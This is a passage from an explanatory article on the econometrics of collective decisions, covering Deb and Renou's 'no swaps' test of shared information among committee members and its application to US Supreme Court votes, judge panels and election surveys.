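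The same calculation gives Justice Stevens a range of 0.25 to 0.89. The ranges of the other seven justices all contain his, so a single standard of proof shared by the whole Court could explain all eighteen vote probabilities. Any more precise estimate of a justice's standard depends on the assumption that signals follow a normal curve.

Even these ranges rely on the assumption that the justices' signals are independent given the state. Deb and Renou instead assume that members share all their information, and ask which voting records are then possible. Their 2021 paper has not appeared in a journal, and Renou still listed it online under *Work in Progress* in 2026.

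### Members who differ only in their standard of proof

In Deb and Renou's basic model, all members see the same evidence, so on each occasion they assign the same probability p to state 1. A member votes 1 if p is above her own threshold π, which is her bias. The researcher sees a finite list of votes and knows nothing about p, the evidence, the thresholds or how the state changes over time. Sincere voting is an equilibrium because a colleague's vote reveals no evidence that a member lacks.

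Two members swap sides if the first votes 1 and the second votes 0 on one occasion, and the reverse happens on another. Deb and Renou's main theorem is that a record fits the model if and only if no two members swap sides.

One half of the proof is short. If Ann votes 1 while Ben votes 0, then p lies above Ann's threshold and below Ben's, so Ann's threshold is lower. If Ben votes 1 while Ann votes 0 on another occasion, Ben's threshold must be lower. Ann's threshold cannot be both lower and higher than Ben's, whatever the evidence was on either occasion.

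For the other half, suppose that a record contains no swaps. Then for any two members, one voted 1 every time the other did, because otherwise each would have voted 1 without the other at some point, which is a swap. A researcher can therefore rank the members from the most to the least frequent voter for 1 and assign thresholds that rise in that order, with equal thresholds for members whose votes are identical. On every occasion, the members who voted 1 come first in this order, so some value of p lies above their thresholds and below everyone else's.

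Shared evidence could always have produced these values of p. For example, evidence that is four times as likely in state 1 as in state 0 raises the odds from 1 to 4, which moves p from 0.5 to 0.8.

The theorem holds only if members strictly prefer the vote they cast. If indifferent members could vote either way, a committee whose members all had threshold p could produce any voting record.

Deb and Renou use a small example to show how such a record can predict votes. Three members have voted twice:

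| Occasion | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first vote puts A's threshold below the other two, and the second puts B's below C's. On a third occasion, only four of the eight possible patterns avoid a swap: all vote 1, only C votes 0, only A votes 1, or all vote 0. More votes would not shorten this list, because the ranking is already complete. But learning that B will vote 0 leaves only the last two patterns, so option 1 cannot win a majority.

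On a court of nine judges with a complete ranking, the model allows 10 of the 512 possible vote patterns. It always allows a unanimous vote for either side, because very strong evidence would persuade every judge.

### A ranking without a scale

The votes in the example show the order of the thresholds but not their values. They fit a committee spread around neutrality, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and p at 0.4 on the first occasion and 0.6 on the second. They also fit a committee whose members all demand near certainty, with thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and p at 0.93 and 0.97. No number of further votes could distinguish these two committees, because changing all the thresholds and values of p in a way that preserves their order leaves every vote the same.

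The test is stronger if the thresholds are known from another source. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, a revised version of the paper, note that a single occasion then refutes the model if a member with a higher threshold votes 1 while a member with a lower one votes 0.

Votes can't show whether members update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Any record without swaps is compatible with Bayesian members, since suitable evidence can justify any sequence of beliefs. A record with swaps rules out members who all arrive at the same belief, whether they use Bayes' rule or misuse the evidence. Votes also can't show that members learned anything, because the same votes would arise if the evidence were worthless and the state were drawn afresh each time with a known probability p.

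The theorem extends to votes among three or more options in a fixed order, such as a set of interest rates. The condition is then that no two members move in opposite directions between two occasions. This version would use the size of a rate-setter's preferred change, which the yes-or-no coding of the Bank of England's votes discards. Deb and Renou also allow some members to prefer a vote of 1 when the state is 0, as a liberal justice might if state 1 favoured a conservative outcome. The researcher must then be able to remove every swap from the record by reversing the votes of some members. Two members' votes can refute even this version if all four combinations occur.

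### Signals that point the same way

It is a strong assumption that members share all their information. But without some link between members' information, any voting record can be explained, because the researcher can choose a separate belief for each member on each vote.

Deb and Renou consider an intermediate case. Members receive private signals of different strengths, but on each occasion all the signals point towards the same state. For example, members may all agree that the news favours state 1 but disagree about how strongly.

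If the state never changes, this model rules out only swaps on consecutive occasions. A member who moves from 1 to 0 must have received news against state 1, so no colleague can have moved from 0 to 1 on the same news. A swap with another vote in between is possible. In the next table, both members have a threshold of 0.5 and a prior of 0.3.

| Occasion | Ann's probability | Ann's vote | Ben's probability | Ben's vote |
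|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both probabilities rise, then fall, then rise again, yet Ann and Ben have swapped sides by the third occasion. The example also shows why we can't rank the thresholds from the votes. Deb and Renou prove that if a record fits this model with one set of thresholds, it fits with any other set.

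If the state can change between occasions, every record is possible. Suppose the state is drawn anew on each occasion and is seldom 1, so that all members start below their thresholds for voting 1. Everyone then receives news in favour of state 1 that is strong enough to persuade the members who vote 1 but too weak to persuade the rest.

The second situation applies to courts, because each legal case has its own right answer. Votes on separate cases can therefore test whether justices share all their information, but not the weaker hypothesis that the same briefs sway justices in the same direction by different amounts.

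### Swaps on the Supreme Court

Iaryczower and Shum had used the same logic nine years earlier to check their assumption that justices do not pool their information before voting. They reasoned that if the justices told one another everything, two of them could not swap sides between two cases of the same kind. They took the nine justices of 1994–2004, grouped cases about the meaning of federal statutes by type of party and by whether the lower courts had agreed, and looked for pairs of justices who swapped sides. They counted ordered pairs, of which nine justices form 72.

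| Plaintiff and defendant | Basic rights | Economics | Criminal | Federalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both private, lower courts agreed | 68 (41 cases) | 44 (31) | 24 (5) | 56 (10) |
| Both private, lower courts disagreed | 70 (44) | 60 (46) | – (1) | 0 (5) |
| US government and private party | 30 (12) | 12 (2) | – (1) | 16 (9) |
| Private party and US government | 48 (9) | 38 (13) | 70 (34) | 0 (3) |
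| Local government and private party | 4 (12) | 0 (2) | 0 (4) | 0 (2) |
| Private party and local government | 12 (12) | 0 (4) | 2 (10) | 0 (6) |

Every count is even because each pair of justices with a swap is counted twice, for example as Scalia and Souter and again as Souter and Scalia. The 68 in the first cell therefore represents 34 of the Court's 36 pairs, and the 44 in economics represents 22. Iaryczower and Shum call the results strong evidence against substantial information sharing.

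The numbers rule out a Court whose justices pool all their information and apply fixed standards of proof without error. They are weaker evidence against a Court whose justices share much of their information, because a pair of justices is counted if they swap sides between just two cases, and 41 cases contain 820 pairs of cases in which that could happen. Suppose two justices share all their information and have the same threshold, but each accidentally casts the opposite of the intended vote in 5% of cases. The probability that they swap sides at least once in 41 cases is still about 0.75.

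Unmeasured differences between cases can also produce swaps. The economics group includes disputes about business regulation, unions and attorneys, and the plaintiff may be an employer in one case and a union in the next. A Republican with the average standards estimated for economics cases requires a probability of 0.42 to vote for a conservative plaintiff and 0.62 to vote for a liberal one. If a Democrat always requires 0.5, and the whole Court puts the probability at 0.45 for an employer and 0.55 for a union, the Republican votes for the employer and against the union, and the Democrat does the reverse, even though they agree about the evidence.

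Deb and Renou turn this problem into a test for discrimination. In their example, two employers see the same applications from three men and three women.

| | Man 1 | Man 2 | Man 3 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Woman 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 invites | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Employer 2 invites | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The two employers disagree in opposite directions about the second man and the second woman, so the full record doesn't fit the model. The decisions about men fit it on their own, with employer 1 having the lower threshold, and so do the decisions about women, with employer 2 having the lower threshold. If both employers read the applications in the same way, at least one must therefore apply a different standard to women than to men. The same reasoning would apply to judges and defendants.

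A researcher could also sort the Supreme Court's cases by the plaintiff's ideological side and count the swaps again. There would be fewer, but that alone would prove little, because smaller groups contain fewer pairs of cases, and a group with a single case cannot contain a swap.

A better measure is how often swaps happen. In his 2026 study of judges who sit together, Sigstad ranked the members of each panel by how often they voted with the prosecution, then looked for swaps, meaning split decisions in which a more lenient judge voted with the prosecution and a stricter colleague did not. Swaps occurred in 42% of 1,516 US Supreme Court cases, 35% of 1,306 cases in a São Paulo appeal court and 49% of 76 cases in a Brazilian superior court. If the judges on each panel shared all their information and each applied one fixed standard, the true figure would be zero.

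But most disagreements follow the ranking. Supreme Court cases with at least one pair out of order have 3.3 such pairs on average, whereas a 5–4 decision has 20 pairs of justices who disagree. The strictest and the most lenient justice were out of order in only 1.1% of cases. The shared-information model therefore describes the justices at the two ends of the Court fairly well but often fails for pairs ranked closer together. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) suggests that a judge may be tough on drug offences and lenient towards white-collar crime, which could explain pairs out of order without private information.

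When judges sit alone, a researcher never sees two votes on the same case, so can't count swaps. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* instead derives what the absence of swaps would imply for defendants' outcomes. The test covers the no-swaps assumption jointly with the others behind a judge-leniency study, including random assignment, so a rejection doesn't show which one failed.

### Different priors or different standards

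Members might share all their evidence and apply the same standard of proof but start from different priors. Deb and Renou claim that votes can sometimes distinguish such a committee from one whose members differ in their standards. The two models allow the same records if the state is fixed, but the model with different priors allows more records, though not all, if the state changes. Their paper leaves out the formal statements and proofs, which they offer on request.

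For example, suppose Ann and Ben both have a threshold of 0.5, but Ann starts with a probability of 0.7 for state 1 and Ben with 0.3. Both know that the state is about to switch. After the switch, Ann's probability is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.7, so they swap sides without any new evidence. They could never swap sides this way if they shared the same belief and differed only in their thresholds.

Some voting records are still impossible, because shared evidence never changes the order of the members' beliefs, and a change in the state can only preserve that order, reverse it or make all the beliefs equal. With three members, the one in the middle can never become the most optimistic, so the three cannot each be the only member to vote 1 on different occasions.

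This distinction is of little use for courts. If two justices permanently disagree about how often plaintiffs are right and see the same evidence in each new case, a researcher again cannot tell from their votes whether they differ in their priors or their biases.

### Allowing any information in models of individual choice

Researchers have also dropped assumptions about signals while keeping a formula for preferences. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, study individuals who choose among several options and may know a great deal or nothing about what each option is worth to them. The individuals' priors belong to the same family, and each individual updates by Bayes' rule on a signal that can take any form.

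Consider again a member who votes 1 in 30% of cases when the prior is one half. If her signal has normal noise, each level of precision implies one bias. Even without any assumption about her signal, her beliefs must average to the prior, 0.5, across all cases. Her belief is at most π when she votes 0, in 70% of cases, and at most 1 when she votes 1. Her average belief is therefore at most 0.7π + 0.3, so π is at least 0.29. Every bias from 0.29 to 1 fits her votes.

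Such bounds are harder to work out by hand when there are more options and more facts about the chooser. Gualdani and Sinha imagine an adviser who knows the state and recommends an option, much like the mediator in the model of deliberating judges. A set of preferences is consistent with the data if some pattern of recommendations reproduces the observed choices and nobody would gain by ignoring the advice. A computer can check this for each candidate set of preferences by linear programming. Other researchers have applied the same idea to firms entering a market and to bidders in auctions.

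Gualdani and Sinha applied the method to survey data on the 2017 British general election. In their model, voters know how far they stand from each party on a few prominent issues, but may be unsure about the candidates' qualities and the parties' positions on more technical questions. They estimated the model three times, assuming that voters knew everything about these matters, that they knew nothing, and that they might know any amount. Some conclusions about preferences no longer clearly held under the third assumption. Predictions of how vote shares would respond to changes in the parties' positions or in other observed facts also depended heavily on the assumption about what voters knew.

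They then simulated an election with fully informed voters. Fewer people abstained, and the two largest parties, the Conservatives and Labour, lost support. They did not need to measure how well informed each voter was, as earlier studies had, but they did assume that voters choose partly by ideological distance.

The approach loses less precision in an election survey than it would in a committee. A survey covers many voters, and the known differences in their distances from the parties help narrow the range of possible preferences. A committee has few members, and nobody records how far a justice stands from each side of a case.

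*Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (2024) studies games in which players act on private information, and derives the least each player must know about the state to explain the observed behaviour. This minimum is as tight as the data allow when players don't respond to one another. When they do, it generally understates what they must know, because a player's action reflects both her view of the state and her guess about what others will do. The same difficulty arises with strategic voters on a committee. Deb and Renou have since studied which data a theory can explain in the labour market, in a 2024 paper with Bharadwaj on the wage patterns that statistical discrimination could produce.
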